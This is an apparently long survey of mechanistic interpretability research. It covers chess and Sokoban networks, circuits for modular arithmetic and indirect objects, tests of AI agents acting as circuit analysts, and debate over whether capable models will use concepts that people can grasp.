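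Many of the directions the researchers found represented familiar ideas or applied only to a single position, so they applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

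The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the first set than from the second. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts. "Novel" here means only that the direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games, so some chess player may already have had the idea.

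### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They solved these puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

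All four players improved. The last column of the table converts the percentages into numbers of puzzles, assuming that three players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. This assumption fits the reported figures.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
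| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle for this concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking a black pawn to advance and attack it, and then retreated to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Players already knew about provoking pawns like this, but Schut and colleagues think the planned queen sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

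The trial is too small to show how well such teaching works. The fourth player's improvement amounts to a single puzzle, and the puzzles in the two tests may have differed in difficulty. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The results also varied between concepts. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but failed to find it in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards. But the scoring may have understated what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

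Still, the trial is evidence that expert humans can learn at least some of what a superhuman system uses. The players learned from examples, without the new words that Hewitt and colleagues would give to machine concepts. The direction v was useful for choosing puzzles, but neither it nor the trial explains how the network's layers compute any of these concepts. The examples also came from AlphaZero's search, so they don't show how much of the planning happens inside the network.

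### Looking ahead inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its search program to find out whether the network considers future moves or relies only on patterns in the current position. Human players and hand-written engines look ahead, so the researchers knew what kind of computation to look for.

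The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so analysts can examine what information it holds at a particular square. In one of the puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

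Activation patching showed that it does. The researchers made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected that of a weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original one, one square at a time. Copying the activations at the destination of the player's second move, such as h4, typically had an effect large enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to only about 37 percent.

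One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the future move's destination back to the first move's destination. Removing that single connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads matched the way pieces move. In a "knight head", for example, each square attends to squares a knight's move away. When the future move was a knight move, blocking the information these heads carried away from its destination seriously impaired the network in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. A simple probe could also predict the player's next move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

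These findings support each other, and most come from interventions, but they don't amount to an algorithm. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how the look-ahead works, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers several lines, but also found that this depends heavily on the position.

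The findings also don't show how much of Leela's play depends on looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500, discarding those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. They deliberately chose positions where look-ahead was likely to matter. In most of these puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the others. In ordinary positions, Leela may rely mainly on simpler patterns.

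### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Even when the network looks ahead, this doesn't always determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final step to the activations of earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. In many puzzles, including some where the right move was an immediate checkmate, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not.

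Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it solved at some layer but got wrong in its final output. They repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on the second group and found much the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The network represented and used the winning continuation, but something later in the network outweighed it.

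Most of the abandoned solutions involved sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had got wrong. In 97 percent of these puzzles, the part of the network that estimates who will win had rated the position after the right move above the one after the network's chosen move.

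An analyst who fully understood the look-ahead but nothing else would have predicted the wrong move in these puzzles. The original look-ahead study could not have revealed this because it excluded the puzzles that Leela got wrong.

### Tracing the whole chess network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more of the computation. They replaced both the MLP and attention layers of a newer version of Leela's network with features, much as Anthropic's researchers had replaced the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test their interpretations, they selected some of the features, wrote a rule for each, and checked how well the feature matched it.

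Some features matched their rules closely. One is active on enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. Of its activations, 97 percent fitted that rule, and it was active in 87 percent of the cases the rule covers. The fit was worse for complex tactics. For a feature that seemed to mark checkmate threats by the enemy queen, 67 percent of activations fitted the rule, but the feature was active for only 10 percent of such threats. Lin and colleagues attribute such low coverage to features that are more specific than the rules. Such a feature may represent a narrower idea that players have no term for, or an arbitrary fragment of a familiar one.

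The researchers also traced a position in which White could checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave 35.8 percent to another move, a pawn capture. Its features represented both the bishop supporting the queen and the defensive reach of an enemy rook. The researchers suggest that the network overvalued defensive considerations around one of White's pawns. They supported this plausible explanation with interventions, and the tracing can be repeated for other positions. But the explanation covers only one mistake and doesn't give a general procedure by which the network chooses moves.

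### How a small network plans in Sokoban

Researchers have come much closer to such a procedure for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network they studied has 1.29 million parameters, about 1 percent as many as Leela's. It learned from rewards alone, without a search program or a description of the rules.

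In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict which direction each box would move from each square. The probes could predict more than 90 percent of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations that the probes read often changed what the network did. The network's plans also improved with more computation. Early in a level, the network sometimes walked in circles without touching a box, and its plan improved faster while it did so. When the researchers gave it six extra rounds of computation at the start, about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared.

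In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then read the plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found some that represent pushing a box in a particular direction. If the "right" channel is active on a square, the plan is to push a box right from there. Other channels represent the player's path or combine several directions. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the plan can include pushing two boxes across the same square at different times.

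The researchers tested these labels by erasing what the channels had stored from one move to the next. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. Changing the box channels produced a different move in 86.3 percent of cases.

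The network builds its plan with small grids of weights, called kernels, that it applies to every square at once. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets start short path segments next to them.
2. Other kernels extend each segment by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 7. The "right" channel first becomes active on squares 1 and 6, then also on 2 and 5, and then on 3 and 4, which completes the path.
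3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels spread these back along the path, which erases it and lets an alternative emerge.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

Kernels that continue a path straight are stronger than those that turn it, so the network turns mainly when it can't go straight. To test the third step, the researchers made the negative activations positive. In one level, the network then planned a path straight through a wall. Across many levels, the change prevented the erasure in 85 percent of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 49 percent of cases in the channels for the next few moves. The researchers think the second figure is lower partly because negative activations in those channels also serve other purposes.

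The account also suggested a way to improve the network. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger boards its paths faded before they were complete. Making the weights that maintain and extend the paths 20 percent stronger allowed it to solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, where before it had failed beyond 15 by 15. Strengthening them further could leave the network stuck on a wrong path.

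### How the procedure compares with textbook search

A search algorithm needs a way to represent states, a model of what each action leads to, a rule for what to explore next, and a way to choose among the results. The Sokoban network has a rough counterpart for each.

| Part of a search algorithm | Textbook version | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | Separate descriptions of possible future positions | Directions of movement marked on a shared grid |
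| Results of actions | Explicit rules | Kernels that move activations one square, with negative values at obstacles |
| What to explore next | The most promising position first | All segments at once, with straight paths favoured |
| Choosing a plan | Comparison of costs or expected results | Competition between channels at each square |

The network differs most from a textbook algorithm in how it chooses between paths. Every move in training carried a small penalty, so a textbook value function would rate a longer path lower, but the path channels don't record length this way. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path is complete sooner and then suppresses the others. In a test level with two partly finished paths, 13 and 7 squares long, the network chose the longer one when each was missing two squares. It chose the shorter one when the longer path was missing three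 squares and the shorter path was missing two.

This may explain why Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing several plans. They had failed to find a value for each plan with a probe, or to show that levels that need more work from A*, a standard search algorithm, also needed more thinking time. In 2025 they found competing paths in the channels, with the strength of the activations partly serving as a value. They knew from textbook search which components to look for, but not what form those components would take.

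The 2025 account contains no new strategy for Sokoban players, but it explains far more of the network's computation than the grandmaster trial did of AlphaZero's. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks of the same design. They don't know whether other designs would learn the same procedure, and parts of the original network's behaviour remain unexplained. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain when it will switch. Moving the player by one square can also change which plan the network chooses, even when this doesn't affect the best solution.

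## What the cases share, and whether the choice of tasks favours known algorithms

The mechanisms in the six cases range from textbook methods to procedures nobody had described before. Three cases cover two mechanisms each, so the table has nine rows.

| Mechanism | Known beforehand | Clue | Familiarity | Later revision | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition: Fourier account | Trigonometry, Fourier transform, a circle in the embedding | Repeating patterns in plots of activations | Known mathematics | How the network combines the angles | 95% of the variation in the logits |
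| Modular addition: pizza | The clock algorithm | The answer's score varied with a − b | Known mathematics | A second frequency in most neurons | 99% of logit variation on single circles, 86% in another, complete network |
| Permutations | Representation theory, the clock algorithm | Neurons took a few values, one per coset | Known mathematics | From matrices to cosets, then to ρ-sets | At least 95% accuracy guaranteed for 45 of 100 networks |
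| Induction heads | Text compression | Attention to earlier copies of the next token | Known algorithm | Less important in large models than proposed | Almost all in-context learning in small models without MLP layers |
| Regression from examples in the prompt | Gradient descent, least squares, ridge regression | None: researchers started from the algorithms | Known algorithm | Deep networks improve faster than gradient descent | One-layer networks closely, deep ones not settled |
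| Addition in language models | School addition, the clock algorithm | Ranges and remainders in neuron plots, traced features | Unfamiliar mechanism with familiar parts | Several accounts, partly compatible | About 75% of GPT-J's performance, not measured for Haiku |
| Line breaks | Subtracting the character count from the line width | Features that each covered a stretch of counts | Unfamiliar mechanism | None so far | No overall figure |
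| Look-ahead in chess | Searching several moves ahead | Sensitivity to the square of a future move | Known idea, no algorithm recovered | The network drops some solutions it finds | Selected puzzles only |
| Planning in Sokoban | Textbook search | Channels that mark directions of movement | Unfamiliar mechanism | It does compare plans | Solved levels fell by 57.6% without the path channels |

The familiarity column involves some judgement. Nobody had described the pizza algorithm before 2023, but its central idea is school trigonometry, so it counts as known mathematics here. Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate with a memorised table of digit sums. Both are familiar, but the school method doesn't use them in parallel.

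Every procedure in the table can be described briefly, because the table lists only mechanisms that somebody has managed to describe.

### Patterns and exceptions

Only induction heads and regression involve known algorithms, and for regression the match is well established only in one-layer networks. Circuit analysis therefore does not require a network to use a known algorithm. The analysts did need existing concepts, such as waves, cosets and curves, to describe what they had found, but they mostly turned to these after noticing something regular in the network. The main exception is regression, where researchers began with a list of algorithms and published explanations based on those algorithms or variants of them.

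Researchers' first accounts tended to describe more familiar algorithms than the accounts that replaced them. For modular addition, the later account replaced adding angles with something closer to averaging points. For permutations, it replaced multiplying matrices with cosets and ρ-sets. Both first accounts were wrong about how the network combines its two inputs. In another case, the later account replaced plain gradient descent with something faster. Sokoban was an exception, because researchers first doubted that the network compared plans and later found that it does, which brought their account closer to textbook search.

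The shares in the last column come from different measures, so they can't be used to rank the cases. Still, the most complete accounts are of small networks. Analysts could try every input in modular addition and permutations, and could inspect every channel in the Sokoban network. In chess, where they could do neither, they have found good evidence of look-ahead but haven't identified the procedure the network uses to choose a move.

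### Selecting tasks and networks

Stander and colleagues say that projects on small networks succeeded largely because a distinct circuit emerged that reflected the true structure of the task. They also studied only networks that had fully grokked, partly because these often have clean circuits that are easier to interpret. Zhong and colleagues worked out the pizza algorithm from networks with circular embeddings, which only about a third of their one-layer networks had. So researchers first chose a task with a clear structure, then chose networks that had learned it cleanly.

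This is the judgement of experienced analysts, and nobody has counted the projects that failed. The closest thing to a comparison is *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, by Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024). They trained one-layer transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as ab + b, all modulo 97. They write that exact analysis is harder for many of these operations because not all of them have an analytical algorithm. So they used summary measures, such as the share of frequencies at least half as strong as the strongest.

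Polynomials that can be factorised often showed a mixture of the patterns for simpler operations. For example, ab + b showed the patterns of both addition and multiplication. Harder polynomials that cannot be factorised showed no clear pattern, but the networks also failed to learn them. The lack of a pattern therefore may not show that analysts can read only what they already know how to compute, because there may have been no mechanism to find.

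Multiplication better illustrates how much depends on the analyst's tools. Furuta and colleagues found that networks used all frequencies about equally for multiplication, but only a few for addition. However, a network could multiply by adding exponents on a clock, because every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 5¹ times 5² is 5³, or 125, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 97. A single wave over the exponents appears as many frequencies if an analyst applies the Fourier transform to the numbers in their usual order, but as one if the analyst first sorts them by exponent. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, hence the title of the 2026 paper on modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock*.

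### A task chosen for its written solution

One of the best-known circuits in a language model completes sentences like "Mary and John were at the park, and John handed a ball to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 does this. They chose the task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", which they wrote down in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

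The model prefers the right name in 99.3 percent of such sentences. To find the responsible heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They replaced what one head sent to a later part of the model with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the right name's lead shrank. The main heads they found correspond roughly to the written steps:

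1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to later heads and steer them away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and some would not appear in any written solution. When the researchers disabled all the name-mover heads, the right name's lead fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. These backup heads may exist because training randomly switched off parts of the model, which favours redundancy. Two other heads lower the right name's logit, perhaps to keep the model from giving it too high a probability. The circuit also includes induction heads, which usually help predict the next token but here signal where "John"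 first appeared.

When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the right name kept 87 percent of its lead. The circuit failed a harder test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. With the worst set removed, the lead in the circuit and the lead in the whole model differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original lead of 3.56. The analysis also left out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first are disabled.

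The researchers then used their account to make the model fail more often. They added a sentence that repeated "Mary", so that both names occurred twice, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 percent. When they repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4 percent. The prediction succeeded, but it follows from the three written steps without any knowledge of the heads, because the steps leave no name to output when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

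Later researchers kept returning to the same task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because its findings could be compared with earlier work on the circuit. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit analysis, the search for circuits has stayed "largely confined to the canonical task set" because activation patching needs pairs of prompts that match in form and differ in the relevant respect, which are hard to construct from ordinary data. This requirement also favours tasks that people understand, because an analyst has to know which difference is relevant before writing the pairs.

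### Networks with known answers

To check whether a method finds the right circuit, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. The resulting networks implement their programs exactly but differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic test networks by training them to imitate a program's internal steps. During training, they replaced an activation with its value for another input, made the same replacement in the program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. They also penalised it if replacing anything outside the intended circuit changed the output. Of the 86 networks, 85 follow short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, and one follows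 a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

These networks are useful for comparing methods. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, one automatic search method clearly outperformed another, where earlier evidence had been ambiguous. But a good score shows only that a method can recover an algorithm someone could write as a program. The training also discourages backup heads like those in GPT-2, because disturbing part of the circuit must change the output exactly as it would in the program. A method could therefore do well on the whole collection and still miss the features that surprised Wang and colleagues.

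With automatic extraction, researchers don't need to propose an algorithm for each network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their program looked for a regular arrangement in the hidden states, used it to translate the states into bits or whole numbers, and searched for short formulas that reproduced every step. For instance, states of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are separated by multiples of 1.5, so the program could relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carried bit.

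The method produced correct Python code for 32 of 62 tasks without using human-written code as a guide. GPT-4 Turbo, given only example inputs and outputs, solved 30 of the 62, but failed 13 of the tasks that the method solved. So a program can extract an algorithm from a network without anyone suggesting the algorithm first.

Michaud and colleagues wrote the list of tasks by hand, however, and favoured tasks whose known algorithms use operations that such networks learn easily, like taking a maximum. They also dropped every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly. The method still failed on 30 of the remaining tasks, so a short written solution to a task does not guarantee that analysts can extract one from a network that performs it. The method can also describe mechanisms only in terms of bits, whole numbers and short formulas, so it would miss any that need other terms.

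### When several explanations pass

The choice of familiar tasks matters more because more than one explanation can pass the standard tests. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in their small exclusive-or network, which outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, or more than 45,000 in total.

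An analyst can interpret the same neuron as different logic gates, because an activation can take more than two values, while a gate is only on or off. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If the analyst counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is. If the cut-off is 1.5, it is an AND gate, which is on only when both inputs are. Both interpretations describe the neuron correctly, but they lead to different accounts of how the rest of the network reaches its answer.

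The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one reading. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the options to one either, because several were equally simple.

These results come from exhaustive counting in tiny networks, so they do not prove that the same holds for large ones. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. In modular addition, which has thousands of inputs, researchers could tell the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm because the two produce different scores for particular pairs of numbers. But more data did not remove the problem in the one larger network Méloux and colleagues examined, which distinguished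 handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. If many explanations pass that test, though, analysts will probably publish the first one that occurs to them, which is likely to be one based on an algorithm they already know. Compact proofs are a stricter test, as they were for permutations, but somebody still has to supply the explanation.

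### Matching brackets without a visible stack

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network has no understandable mechanism because the expected one is missing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with sequences of nested brackets, in which the network must predict which bracket can close next. After "( [ ]", for example, only ")" can close. Programmers solve this with a stack, a pile where they put each opening bracket on top and remove it when the matching closing bracket arrives. The top of the pile is therefore always the bracket to close next. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that attended to exactly this bracket.

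Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a head. They assumed that the first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). Under a few further conditions, the second layer can support perfect predictions at every length if and only if each opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel out. If a pair didn't fully cancel, inserting it enough times would outweigh the information about which bracket is still open.

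Many attention patterns meet this condition, including a uniform one that gives every position the same weight. Uniform attention can work as a tally. In "( [ ]", the round bracket adds an entry for "round, depth 1". The opening square bracket adds an entry for "square, depth 2", which the closing square bracket cancels, so only "round, depth 1" remains. Since one bracket is still open, the network looks up the entry for depth 1 and predicts ")". Networks with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99 percent accurate.

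Networks that could learn their own attention were at least 97 percent accurate on sequences of the length used in training, but most did not develop the stack-like pattern. Their attention varied greatly with the random starting weights. On a measure of how much the patterns differed between networks, standard two-layer networks scored 2.2 to 2.3, against 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

An analyst who looked for a stack in the attention alone would see noise, although the tally is as easy to explain as the stack. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine one part of a network at a time, and say that their criticism does not contradict work on whole circuits. They also don't claim that their trained networks learned a perfect tally. The networks made many more errors on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Training that encouraged pairs to cancel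 improved their performance, as expected from the theorem.

### AI agents as analysts

If AI agents could analyse circuits, researchers could study many more tasks, including ones for which they have no candidate algorithm. Some of this analysis, such as locating a circuit, doesn't require explaining how the circuit works. *MechRL* (2026) trained a program by trial and error to locate circuits. The program recovered the established components for twelve behaviours and also worked on behaviours outside its training, but locating a circuit does not show what it computes.

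In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on that harder step. They gave Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, the components of six published circuits and the tools to run experiments on them. The agent proposed, tested and revised hypotheses about each component, and its descriptions agreed fairly well with the published ones. But a version that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments did about equally well.

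One possible reason is that Claude could already produce some of the answers without doing the analysis. When the researchers asked it about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from those in the original paper. For another circuit, which tracks what is in each of several boxes, it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

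To test whether the agent used the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled ones, which would not affect an agent that relied only on memory. The agent's descriptions of the indirect-object heads became much worse once shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so it did use the evidence. Below that level the descriptions hardly changed, either because the agent made up for the lost evidence from memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

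The agent was not always mistaken when it disagreed with a published account. For example, it found no consistent support for the label "previous-token head" on one head in the model Pythia-160M. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, that head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. An evaluation that treats published descriptions as the right answers would have penalised the agent for this finding.

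In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided published circuits by using 84 of the program-based networks from *InterpBench*. They left out the indirect-object task because models might remember it. Their agents again received the components in advance. The best agent sorted 79 percent of components correctly into five general roles. Agents described the overall task correctly for at most 83 percent of networks. Their detailed descriptions of single components were weaker, with a top average score of 0.59 out of 1.

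The agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but often tested them badly, with incomplete experiments or faulty code. When Khan and colleagues gave a general coding agent 31 of the networks and no prescribed procedure, it ran a causal intervention on only 15. It never loaded four of the networks, and inferred their mechanisms from example inputs and outputs. This shortcut works well on networks that follow short, familiar programs, but it would fail wherever a network solves the task in an unexpected way.

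The agents also analysed a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. The circuit was published after the reported end of the agents' training data, so they were unlikely to have seen it in training. Human judges rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct for eight of the ten components, and GPT-5.4's for six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the tasks of the artificial networks best, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for its causes. This is only one circuit, but the change in ranking suggests that scores on compiled programs are a poor guide to how agents will do on trained models.

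Newer models will probably write better experiments, but their training data will also include more published circuits. Tests on unpublished circuits will therefore become more important. Ideally, these would include some circuits where the agent's first guess, based on the task, is wrong.

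## Whether more capable models will use concepts people can grasp

People can follow every mechanism that circuit analysis has recovered so far, but most of these mechanisms come from small networks or simple tasks. More capable models may use concepts that people lack. Some of these concepts may only be unknown, as the ρ-set was before Wu and colleagues described it. Anyone can now learn that idea from the corners of a triangle. Other concepts may be unknowable, meaning that no explanation would let a person grasp them. An analyst who fails to explain a concept can't easily tell which kind it is, because another analyst might succeed.

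### The principle of explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if a model relies on it but nobody can translate it into human terms. They argue that if most of a model's important concepts were alien, it would be unclear how mechanistic interpretability could proceed. The field therefore depends on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

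Both forms of the principle cover only systems "with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The knowledge condition seems meant to exclude systems that merely memorise answers. The complexity condition limits the principle to systems that people are in some sense equipped to explain, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining these classes to later work. Without a definition, nobody can test the principle, because a defender could place any incomprehensible model outside the class.

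"Understandable" is a generous standard here, since people may take as long as they need and use notes, tools and good explanations. But the explanation should be fairly short, and its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights. If it grew with the square root of that number, for instance, a model with a million times as many weights would need an explanation a thousand times as long, which could still be too much for one person.

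Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They argue only that the field needs the weak form, and that researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it. They do mention an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently general mind can understand any other. But simulating a system is different from understanding it. A person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a network and still not understand why it gives its answers.

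Another part of their paper comes closer to a supporting argument. Networks make accurate predictions about cases they have never seen, which would be a miracle if they had not captured some real structure in the world. A system with structure can be described more briefly than by listing everything it does. This is a good reason to think there is something to explain, but it doesn't follow that people can understand the explanation. The paper also lists limits on human memory, speed and attention as reasons they might not.

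Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways the principle could be true. Machines and people might arrive at the same concepts, or machines might have different concepts that people can learn. AlphaZero's teachable chess concepts are evidence that people can learn at least some concepts that differ from their own.

### Clearer at first, then stranger

Chris Olah, who helped start the Circuits programme, expects models to become easier to understand for a while and then harder. Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, who called the description "pretty accurate" in a comment.

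Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Larger ones are confusing because, in Olah's view, they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. He expects concepts to become clearer as models approach human ability, then to stay clear but grow increasingly alien as models surpass it. His evidence was that better image classifiers had clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet.

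Olah uses "alien" in a milder sense than Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. Olah's conjecture is mainly about concepts that people don't know yet and that will take more effort to learn as models improve. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, Olah guessed that it had abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. With further improvement in models, such abstractions would take "more and more effort to understand".

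Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, found the evidence weak when he reviewed Hubinger's post. Nobody had worked out how the classifiers compute their seemingly human concepts, and a wide enough search for images that strongly activate a neuron turns up bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. He added that even clear concepts can be hard to find. Neuroscientists can't identify people's concepts from the wiring of their brains, even though people understand those concepts easily.

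Results since then are mixed. Haiku is good at placing line breaks and uses an unusually clear mechanism to do it, which fits the rising part of the curve. Lin and colleagues' rules poorly matched the chess network's features for complex tactics. This could be an early sign of alien concepts, or the researchers may have written the wrong rules.

The conjecture also seems to assume that concepts lie on a single scale from worse to better, with human concepts somewhere in between. If concepts can differ in other ways too, a model could surpass human ability without ever using human concepts.

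Defenders of the conjecture reply that the world constrains a model's concepts more than this suggests. Trees form such an obvious group that any observer who had to make predictions about life on Earth would probably notice them. A concept like betrayal depends more on how people think, but a system that deals with people has to predict them too.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that the answer depends on the kind of concept. Concepts for things people perceive, such as dogs, will probably stay recognisable, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts are likely to change. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' account of matter, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay also predicts new concepts in areas where people have none yet, which will serve a particular purpose, as "pawn" does in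 chess. If this is right, an analyst might recognise the objects a model is reasoning about but not the theory it applies to them.

### Do models converge on the same concepts?

The natural abstractions hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed, holds that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different systems should end up with similar ones. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example in its favour. Goodfire's researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. But biologists had already drawn that tree, so the researchers knew what to look for. The result doesn't show how many of Evo 2's other concepts have no counterpart in biology.

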